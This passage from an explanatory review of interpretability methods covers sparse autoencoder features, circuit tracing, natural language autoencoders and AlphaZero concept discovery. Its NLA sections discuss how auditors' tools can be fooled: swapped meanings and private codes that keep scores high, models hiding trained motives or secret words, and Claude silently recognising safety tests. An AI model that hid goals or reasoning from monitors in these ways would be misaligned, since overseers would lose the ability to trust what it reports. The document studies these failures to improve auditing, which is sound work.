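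To link features into a circuit, Ameisen and colleagues replace part of the model's calculation with features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They compute how much each active feature adds to each later one. Even for a short prompt, the resulting graph can have millions of connections. An algorithm then removes the weaker parts, and the smaller graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains a fifth less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and name the groups.

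Finally, researchers test the circuit by suppressing or boosting a group of features in the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for this prompt, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, which combines with a "say a capital" group to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path to the answer. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

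| Step | What it produces | Who supplies the words |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Lists of numbers | Nobody |
| Finding features | Directions | Nobody, though researchers choose how many to allow |
| Labelling | A description of each feature | A person or another language model |
| Linking | A graph of named groups | A person, or lately another language model |
| Testing | New outputs, such as "Sacramento" | The model itself, with a person judging whether they fit the labels |

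In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model takes over the job of grouping features, using their descriptions. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 out of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. This saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the descriptions carries over into the groups.

### When the label is wrong

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results in an open model, Llama 3.1. They used public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. The language model o4-mini had written the features' labels. Some features worked as their labels suggested. One labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Given the words "My favorite drink is", Llama wrote about margaritas, but when this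 feature was boosted, it wrote about coffee.

Another feature, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave Llama a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, and it continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the feature, it used words like "casket" instead. A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" also responded to "morsel" and "morals".

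Other labels were misleading in less obvious ways. A feature labeled as being about drinks such as wine and coffee was active on "cup of poison" but inactive on "coffee" alone. Another, labeled as being about mentions of climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens. Five features in layer 18 had different coffee-related labels, so the researchers wrote ten terms to fit each label. The matching feature responded more strongly than the other four on only two of the five lists.

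A feature for the letters "coff" does less to undermine the claim that autoencoders find human concepts than Ronge and colleagues think. Ameisen and colleagues report that features in late layers often promote particular tokens, and this feature is in layer 29 of 32, so "the letters coff" may be an accurate description that o4-mini failed to write. But a reader who sees only the label can't know that. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples and didn't have the resources for a representative sample, so their study doesn't show how common such errors are.

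The coffin feature is active in more cases than its label covers, but a feature can also be active in fewer. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten new ones of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate it. Because the method doesn't use labels, a badly worded label can't cause a low score.

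Researchers tested features from a very large autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages were fair, the researchers had human judges compare 62 that had failed to activate the feature with the original examples. The judges found 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

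The six per cent figure excludes about four fifths of the sampled features, which the researchers had set aside because they were too rare to test or stopped responding when the passages were shortened. Sensitivity also tended to be lower in larger autoencoders. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. A feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because a more specific feature covers it, and the penalty on activity discourages using both. An auditor who relied on a "harmful requests" feature could therefore miss a whole category of harmful requests, and the examples behind the label would not show the omission.

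A third error is to assume that a feature causes a behaviour because its activity goes along with that behaviour, which is often how researchers choose features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a simple counterexample. Suppose two numbers inside a network are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone has no effect. Watching the network process ordinary text would never reveal this, because the two numbers never differ. The paper proves more generally that if an intervention pushes the activations in a direction in which the observed examples never vary, those examples are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative.

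They then switched off single features in four open models and compared two ways of predicting the effect. One used the correlation between a feature's activity and the output, and the other used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations. Where switching off a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the correlation did so in 17% to 35%. The correlation method scored below the 50% expected from guessing because it used only the last position in the prompt. For features active only at earlier positions, it predicted no effect, which counted as wrong.

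In an example chosen for illustration, a model completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature with the strongest statistical link to the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

An explanation that cites an active feature can imply that the feature affected the model's output. If a bank told an applicant that a "late payments" feature was highly active in her case, she would assume that it had lowered her score. The bank would be justified in implying this only if it had measured the feature's effect on her score.

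### One model, several sets of features

An auditor who trains a second sparse autoencoder on the same activations may get different features, even though the model hasn't changed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported this finding in a 2025 paper, "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features", which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites.

Training starts from random numbers and improves them in small steps. If many sets of directions rebuild the activations about equally well with about equally little activity, the starting point determines which set training reaches. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that features are not a unique decomposition of what a model does. They also cite evidence that individual features can be unstable across training runs while the larger spaces containing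 them recur. Similarly, two people can describe the same routes on a map, one using distances north and east and the other using distances north-east and south-east, and both be correct.

The size of the autoencoder also affects which features it finds. Ronge and colleagues recount that Anthropic found one "San Francisco" feature with an autoencoder of one million features, two with four million, and eleven with 34 million. It would therefore be odd to ask how many San Francisco concepts the model really has. An auditor can still check which conclusions hold across different sizes and starting points, and could report only those.

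### Whose categories are they?

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, base a general objection on such difficulties. They argue that features and graphs are surrogates, simpler objects that stand in for the model. To make a surrogate readable, researchers have to divide the computation into parts and name them. These divisions come largely from the researchers, but a reader can easily mistake them for the model's own concepts. Pafla and colleagues use Brian Cantwell Smith's term "inscription error" for imposing one's own categories on a system, reading them back off it, and treating them as a discovery.

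The main evidence for this objection is the supernodes, which are groups of features shown as a single node. *Circuit Tracing* openly describes how the researchers made them, and some of the details support the objection. For a prompt whose answer was the acronym "DAG", they merged three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because all that mattered there was that the word starts with D. In another graph, their "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. The researchers say they group features by whatever aspect matters for the claim they are making. That is a reasonable way to draw a diagram, but someone who sees a box marked "Michael Jordan" with an arrow to "basketball" would probably imagine something tidier inside the model.

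Automating explanations doesn't remove the problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a test of a system that explains circuits. The test compares the system's explanations with those that human researchers gave in six earlier studies. A match shows that the system reproduces the researchers' categories, even if those categories divide up the model badly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists "Interpretation vs. Truth" among the field's open problems.

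The objection applies more strongly to labels and groups than to the features themselves, because the autoencoder finds the features without being given any words. Researchers do still decide, though, that activity should be sparse and how many features to allow.

Pafla and colleagues also claim, more radically, that the things people want explained take shape in what people do with a system, so looking inside it won't explain them. This is hard to accept as a general rule. Whether Claude carried the 1 depends on its calculation, and nothing its users do can settle it. Pafla and colleagues accept that methods of this kind can help experts with auditing and debugging, and they mainly criticize explanations meant for everyday users of chatbots. The claim is much more plausible when limited to those explanations.

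### What a successful intervention proves

Researchers who build circuits have a good reply to the charge of inscription, which is that they read their own categories into the model. Replacing the "Texas" group of features with "California" makes the model answer "Sacramento", which shouldn't happen if the group were only a category in the researchers' heads. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, so the results could have proved them wrong.

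How much an intervention supports a feature's label depends on which rival labels it could have ruled out. If Ronge and colleagues had suppressed their layer 29 feature only on a prompt about breakfast, and the word "coffee" had disappeared, the intervention would have worked but the label would still have been wrong. The funeral sentence exposed the mistake because "coffee" and "coff" lead to different predictions there, just as a husky in snow separates "wolf" from "snow". The Dallas result leaves a similar doubt. It shows that the "Texas" group has something to do with the answer, but the group might stand for Texas or only for something like "place governed from Austin". Researchers could test this by checking whether the same features affect answers about the state's neighbours or its oil industry.

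Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a part matters and showing what it does. In their example from neuroscience, briefly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions too. Language models can have the opposite problem. When researchers switch off one part of a model, later parts sometimes compensate, which makes the missing part look less important than it was.

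Tests of the addition circuit broadly support the explanation but don't confirm every detail. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude gave 98 as the sum of 36 and 59. The tens digit was still correct, and the last digit was 8, as it would be for 9 plus 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. The results support separate paths for the rough size and the last digit, but the researchers warn against reading much into the exact figures.

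Some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention is also automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold part of the model fixed during their interventions, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. They therefore treat changes in the model's actual answers as the most important evidence. They also say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. (Pafla and colleagues put the share at 35%.)

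Within these limits, if a varied set of interventions succeeds, we can say that a part of the computation matters and that its label predicts what happens in cases like those tested. This doesn't show that the label names the model's own concept. An externalist would add that what a feature stands for may depend partly on things outside the network. But an engineer repairing a fault usually doesn't need to settle that question, as long as the label keeps predicting correctly.

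### Tests with readers

Even an accurate circuit helps only people who can understand it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts tools of this kind for non-experts, notes that almost all the evidence on how people read interpretability results concerns other methods. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment testing whether people other than a method's developers could understand a circuit or use one to predict or correct a language model's behavior.

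Several studies come close to testing this. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people began a test on two features from an image model. For each feature, they saw five pictures that strongly activated it, described what the pictures had in common, and then predicted how active the feature would be on other pictures, so their answers could be checked. But the features were for bare branches and bodies of water, which are easy to recognize in a photograph, and even these took participants 25 minutes on average. The test also covered only what activates a feature, which is just the first step in understanding how the model reaches a decision.

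Other studies examine tools for exploring features, with users who have had some preparation. The 12 students who evaluated *ConceptViz* (2025) had all taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants had a tutorial and practice questions, then explored a classifier's features for half an hour and gave their opinions in an interview.

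*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) did include beginners, but asked them to rate the explanations. For one of its two systems, beginners rated the explanations 4.29 out of 5 for correctness, while experts rated them 3.63. Beginners are the least able to judge whether an explanation of a network is correct, so their higher ratings may only mean that they noticed fewer faults.

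Many audiences may never need a circuit. Sarkar notes that someone who asks a language model for a spreadsheet formula mainly needs to know what the formula does and whether it is right, and that an account of the model's mechanism could confuse them. Engineers and some auditors do need to understand the mechanism, and researchers could test their understanding with the addition circuit. One group would see the graph, and another would see only Claude's explanation that it carried the 1. Both would then predict what happens to the sum of 36 and 59 when someone suppresses the features for a final 6 or a final 9. People who understood the graph should predict that the last digit changes and the tens digit stays the same, which is what happened in both cases. Other people couldn't work this out from knowing arithmetic.

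## Does translating a model's activations into English explain them?

Features mean little to a reader until someone labels them, and grouping them into a circuit takes even trained researchers a lot of work. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that skips both steps by turning activations directly into English. The method, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses two language models. The verbalizer writes a text from an activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents this as a method that "does speak for itself". The text is easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes, but it is harder to establish whether it is true.

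### From an activation to a text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make the verbalizer and the reconstructor from copies of the model they want to explain. They take the list of numbers, h, that this model computes for one token at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. They insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, with an instruction to describe it. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, z. The reconstructor receives only z and outputs another list of numbers, R(z).

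Training makes the two lists match as closely as possible, by minimising the squared distance between them:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

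The reconstructor learns from the difference between its output and the original activation. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and training makes it more likely to write texts like those that led to good reconstructions.

The loss doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the verbalizer's text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a warm start, using summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 of what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each text snippet. They train the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

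In the main phase of training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the way it wrote after the warm start. Leaving aside some details, the verbalizer V tries to maximise

−‖h − R(z)‖² − β × KL(V, V₀)

V₀ is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far V's word choices have moved from V₀'s, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Opus 4.5 writes its summaries from the text alone, without seeing any activations, so they are guesses about what would matter to a model reading that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

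### What researchers have done with NLAs

The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. To find out what else the texts conveyed, the researchers had language models use them to answer questions about the input or about the explained model's behaviour. Scores on five such tests rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy at classifying the input rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model that read the input directly would probably do well on all five tests. The results therefore don't show that anyone needs an NLA.

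Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a harder test. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify an essay writer's native language, a book's period and a blogger's age group. With almost every phrasing of the questions, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations, written by a natural language autoencoder (NLA), than from the documents. The NLA apparently brought out information that Qwen could not report when asked. Some of that information may have come from the verbalizer, the part of the NLA that writes the descriptions, because it is also a language model and can draw its own inferences.

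The best evidence that the texts are related to the model's behaviour comes from editing them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA text for the line break already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's real activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, although some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

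In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text made odd answers more common than a random change to the activation did. The edit didn't mention which number to give, so it can't have worked just by inserting the answer. However, the setup was fragile, and the reward's effect didn't appear in the public version of the model.

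NLAs have also helped with audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model had misidentified the user as a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. In a separate test, AI agents had to discover a motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. In a simpler test, described in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the differences in activations between models trained to hide a secret word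 and the original models, and recovered the word in most cases.

### False statements about the input

One NLA text about the carrot poem quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common. Statements about theme were more reliable than statements about details, and most false statements were at least related to the input. For example, an NLA might correctly identify a passage as Korean royal history but name a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

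The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training in the Claude NLAs. Training might be expected to lower it, because deleting a true statement from the text tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the model, the input contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. These figures may overstate the problem, since a correct statement about what the model was going to write next could count as unsupported.

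An example from Lek and colleagues suggests why false statements persist in NLA text. The input gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA text contained "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both names are wrong, but they indicate that the sentence is about someone's real name, which may be most of the information the reconstructor needs.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this idea by changing one claim at a time and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims by a released NLA made a detectable difference. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed information known to be in the activations. Still, paraphrasing the text did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking its content words ruined it, so the reconstruction score seems to depend mainly on the text's gist.

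An auditor may need the details of a conversation as well as its gist. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had a language model pick the true account of a conversation from a set that also held eight false ones, each with one or two details changed. On a scale where 0% is the result with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, the language model scored 12% with NLA texts for one explained model and about 25% with those for another. It scored between 92% and 100% when it read the conversation itself. When the false accounts described entirely different conversations, several ways of using the first model's NLA scored between 58% and 74%.

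### Swapping the sentences

An NLA could score well even if its sentences meant the opposite of what they seem to mean. Suppose it explains only two activations. The verbalizer writes "The model suspects a test" for the activation that occurs when a model treats a request as a test, and "The model takes the request at face value" for the one that occurs when the model treats a request as genuine. The reconstruction errors are 0.3 and 0.2, an average of 0.25.

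Now suppose the verbalizer swaps the two sentences before sending them, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. For the first activation, the verbalizer sends "The model takes the request at face value". The reconstructor turns this back into "The model suspects a test" and rebuilds the activation as before, with an error of 0.3. The second error is still 0.2, so the average is still 0.25. But an auditor who reads the sentences as English will get both cases backwards.

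The same is true of any one-to-one rule, s, for replacing texts with other texts, as long as the reconstructor applies the reverse rule, s⁻¹:

R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The rebuilt activation is the same for every h, so every score based on comparing it with the original is the same too. Denamganaï proves this and concludes that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a person will learn the truth from the text. The score doesn't determine what the words mean, much as pointing at a rabbit doesn't determine what a word means for Quine's linguist.

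A defender of NLAs can reply that a real one is very unlikely to do this, because both models start from ordinary English summaries and the penalty discourages large departures from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also paraphrased the texts, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the choice or order of words, but weaker evidence against a swap of meanings, because a reconstructor that mapped "suspects a test" to its opposite might well do the same with the French translation. The rabbit experiment is more useful here. When the researchers wrote "mouse", the model wrote about a mouse, so the reconstructor must have mapped the word to something like its ordinary meaning.

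This defence is reasonable, but it depends on the warm start, the penalty and the edits, not on the reconstruction score. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner warm-started an NLA on implausible explanations. It reached an FVE of 0.68, close to a standard NLA's 0.70, but only 0.7% of its claims counted as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA.

Less extreme versions of the swap do occur. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In all five runs with the standard method, the two models developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording.

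### Identifying an activation and describing it

Even if every word has its ordinary meaning, a text can be wrong about what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine an NLA text with two parts. The first part states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be all the reconstructor needs to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation, regardless of whether the claim was true.

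Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police lineup, where a witness's description may be good enough to pick out the suspect without showing what the suspect did. They also return to the circuit that gets from Dallas to Austin. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first gives a reader any idea of how Texas came into the calculation. If a reconstructor needed only the information that the activation concerned Texas, both descriptions would score equally.

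The edits are the obvious counterexample, since changing "reward" to "penalty" changed the model's choices in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice. They deny that this shows it was a belief about rewards, because a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs might respond to the edit in the same way. They are right, but interventions on circuits have a similar weakness, since the "Texas" features might stand for something narrower than Texas. An NLA text that has passed an editing test therefore has much the same kind of support as a circuit, though most NLA texts have not been tested this way.

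Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree that the texts need outside support. They use NLAs to generate hypotheses, which they then check with other methods, as they did with the Russian answers. Šekrst and Geld object that auditors lack these other methods when they most need them, for example when a model may be hiding a goal or a suspicion that it is being tested.

Anthropic applied such checks to NLA texts suggesting that Claude suspected it was being tested. It reports that the texts indicated Claude recognised a test in 16% of cases in an exercise about destructive coding, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% for ordinary conversations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and pushing the activations towards awareness of testing raised it. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern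 would appear if the activations merely registered how artificial a prompt looked. Anthropic also found a low rate for real requests flagged as harmful, which can resemble safety tests. This makes Šekrst and Geld's explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

If an NLA text doesn't mention something, that is also only weak evidence that the activations don't encode it. In one test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA texts for nearby tokens didn't mention this suspicion.

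Two results on the causes of model behaviour support Šekrst and Geld's distinction. Denamganaï tested whether NLA texts reveal that a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer. A simple classifier could detect this from the activations, but the texts never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and similar tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone when predicting whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In that experiment, NLAs failed a version of the simulation test.

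Šekrst and Geld sensibly recommend that NLA reports separate the part of a text that identifies an activation from the part that describes its role, and that auditors test the second part by intervention before relying on it. They also suggest assuming that claims about the model's processing are wrong at least as often as claims about the input. This is harder to justify, because NLAs are more reliable about themes than details, and nobody knows whether claims about processing are more like claims about themes or claims about details.

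### Attempts at repair

Dingeto's proposal, from July 2026, is to change the model that needs explaining. While the model trains, simple classifiers try to read chosen facts from its activations, such as which words occurred recently. Their errors count towards the model's own loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifiers' loss

The weight w sets how much the classifiers influence training. The model learns to store the chosen facts in a form that a simple classifier, or probe, can decode. A new probe can then check a verbalizer's output. Dingeto calls this decodability supervision.

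In the artificial stories it worked almost perfectly. New probes read all of the chosen facts, new NLAs stated nearly all of them correctly, and no private codes appeared. The results were more modest for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text:

| Measure | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Words named by the verbalizer that were really in the input | 6% | 44% |
| Chosen words in the input that the verbalizer named | 7% | 29% |
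| How often a probe ranked a true claim above a false one | 82% | 96% |
| The same, after an adversary had inserted lies chosen to keep the reconstruction score high | 51% | 95% |

The last row is the most impressive, since guessing would give 50%. But the protection covers only facts chosen in advance, and developers have to build it in during training. The method also shows only what an activation stores, not how the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour hardly changed. The method can therefore catch false statements about the input, but it doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld.

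*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a separate question-answering check. One model tries to recover the input text from a single activation. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then answers questions using only the recovered text. If an answer is wrong, anyone can check whether the information was missing from that text. To improve the first model, the researchers had it write eight versions for each activation and trained it to prefer those with higher scores. Gist and detail each made up 35% of the score, and correct names and numbers the remaining 30%.

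On activations from Llama 3.1, their method scored 0.63 for gist, compared with 0.45 for the best existing method they tested, and 0.62 for detail, compared with 0.53. On 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, it invented a patient's name 10% of the time, compared with 87% to 99% for three rivals. It avoided inventing names mostly by leaving them out, and gave the correct name only 3% of the time.

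The study didn't compare the new method with an NLA, so it doesn't show that the method makes fewer errors than one. Qwen3-32B both supplied most of the training scores and judged the main test, which may have inflated the results. The count of invented names doesn't have this problem because it used fixed rules. The method aims to recover the input, which an auditor usually has already, so it can't show how the model interpreted that input.

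Two other repairs keep the NLA but change its reward. Lek and colleagues reward a text for narrowing down the range of possible activations instead of for matching a single one. Compared with their standard NLAs, this reduced the share of contradicted or unsupported claims from 84% to 72% for one model, 78% to 61% for another and 81% to 73% for a third. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones briefly at the end of training. This made the texts substantially more accurate, but applying it throughout training made them vague, an example of how Grice's maxims of saying enough and saying only what is true can conflict.

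### Who reads the texts?

Although the main attraction of NLAs is that people can read them, the tests almost always used other readers.

| Study | Reader | Reader's task |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Language models, including Claude as an auditing agent | Answer questions, find a hidden motive |
| Dingeto | Reconstructors and probes | Rebuild activations, check claims |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Answer questions about the input |
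| Lek and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Answer questions, check claims and writing |
| Denamganaï | Reconstructors and a language model | Pick out the true account |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B and language-model judges | Report hidden information, explain errors |

People take part mainly as graders. Two members of Fraser-Taliente's team graded 186 NLA texts by hand for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, and they agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. This agreement shows that the automatic grader applied their standard well, but not what a reader outside the team would understand from the texts or whether that reader could tell a true statement from an invented one.

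A language model is the right reader to test if an AI agent will carry out the audit by searching thousands of NLA texts. But a language model is a poor substitute for a regulator or a journalist, for the same reasons that simulators are unreliable stand-ins for people. Fluent explanations raised the confidence of Hong and Roth's volunteers far more than their accuracy, and NLA texts could easily do the same.

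Anthropic's researchers have learned to look for recurring themes in the texts, distrust names and quotations, and seek confirmation elsewhere. An outsider would need to learn this too. Someone who saw the passage about the white jacket but not the poem would have no reason to doubt that the jacket was there.

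## Can people learn concepts that only the model has?

An NLA describes activations in English, and people invented English words for the distinctions they make. If a model sorts chess positions or loan applicants in some other way, any description in existing words will be inexact, even if none of it is made up.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) assumes that this happens often. One of its examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI model whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name can lead people to assume that the unit responds to whatever they would call sentiment, much as the label "coffee" hid a feature's response to "coffin". Another example is a move that AlphaGo made in 2016 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and according to the paper, nobody has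 yet understood the general idea behind it.

### Looking for new ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned only by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

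AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, using a neural network to judge the positions. From each search, the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero rated best and some that it rated lower, and recorded the network's activations after every move. They then looked for a direction v in the activations that satisfies

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every move t

Here zₜ⁺ denotes the activations after t moves of the best continuation, and zₜ⁻ the activations after t moves of a worse one. The product measures how far the activations point along v, so v represents something the better plan always has at least as much of. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many directions can meet these conditions, so they chose the nonzero one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours directions that involve few of the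 network's units. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, differed on the best move.

Most of the directions found this way were useless or already familiar, and two filters removed them. The first tested whether another program could learn the concept. The researchers collected positions in which the direction satisfied the inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the concepts they report in detail, students learned more from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The students also did better on random positions, so part of the benefit was general improvement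 at chess.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild v from each set:

novelty = error with directions from human games − error with directions from AlphaZero's games

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A positive score means the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it doesn't prove that no person has ever thought of the concept. They admit that judging novelty from a human point of view is partly subjective.

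### Four grandmasters

All four participants had won a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts, different for each player, over three phases with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they looked for the best move. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

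| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth gain as 6 points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but a player who values the queen as people normally do would be unlikely to look for this use of it. On new puzzles for the same concept, the grandmaster's score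 rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. If it is close to that minimum, the average gain is still about 2.7 standard errors above zero. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, so an easier final set probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

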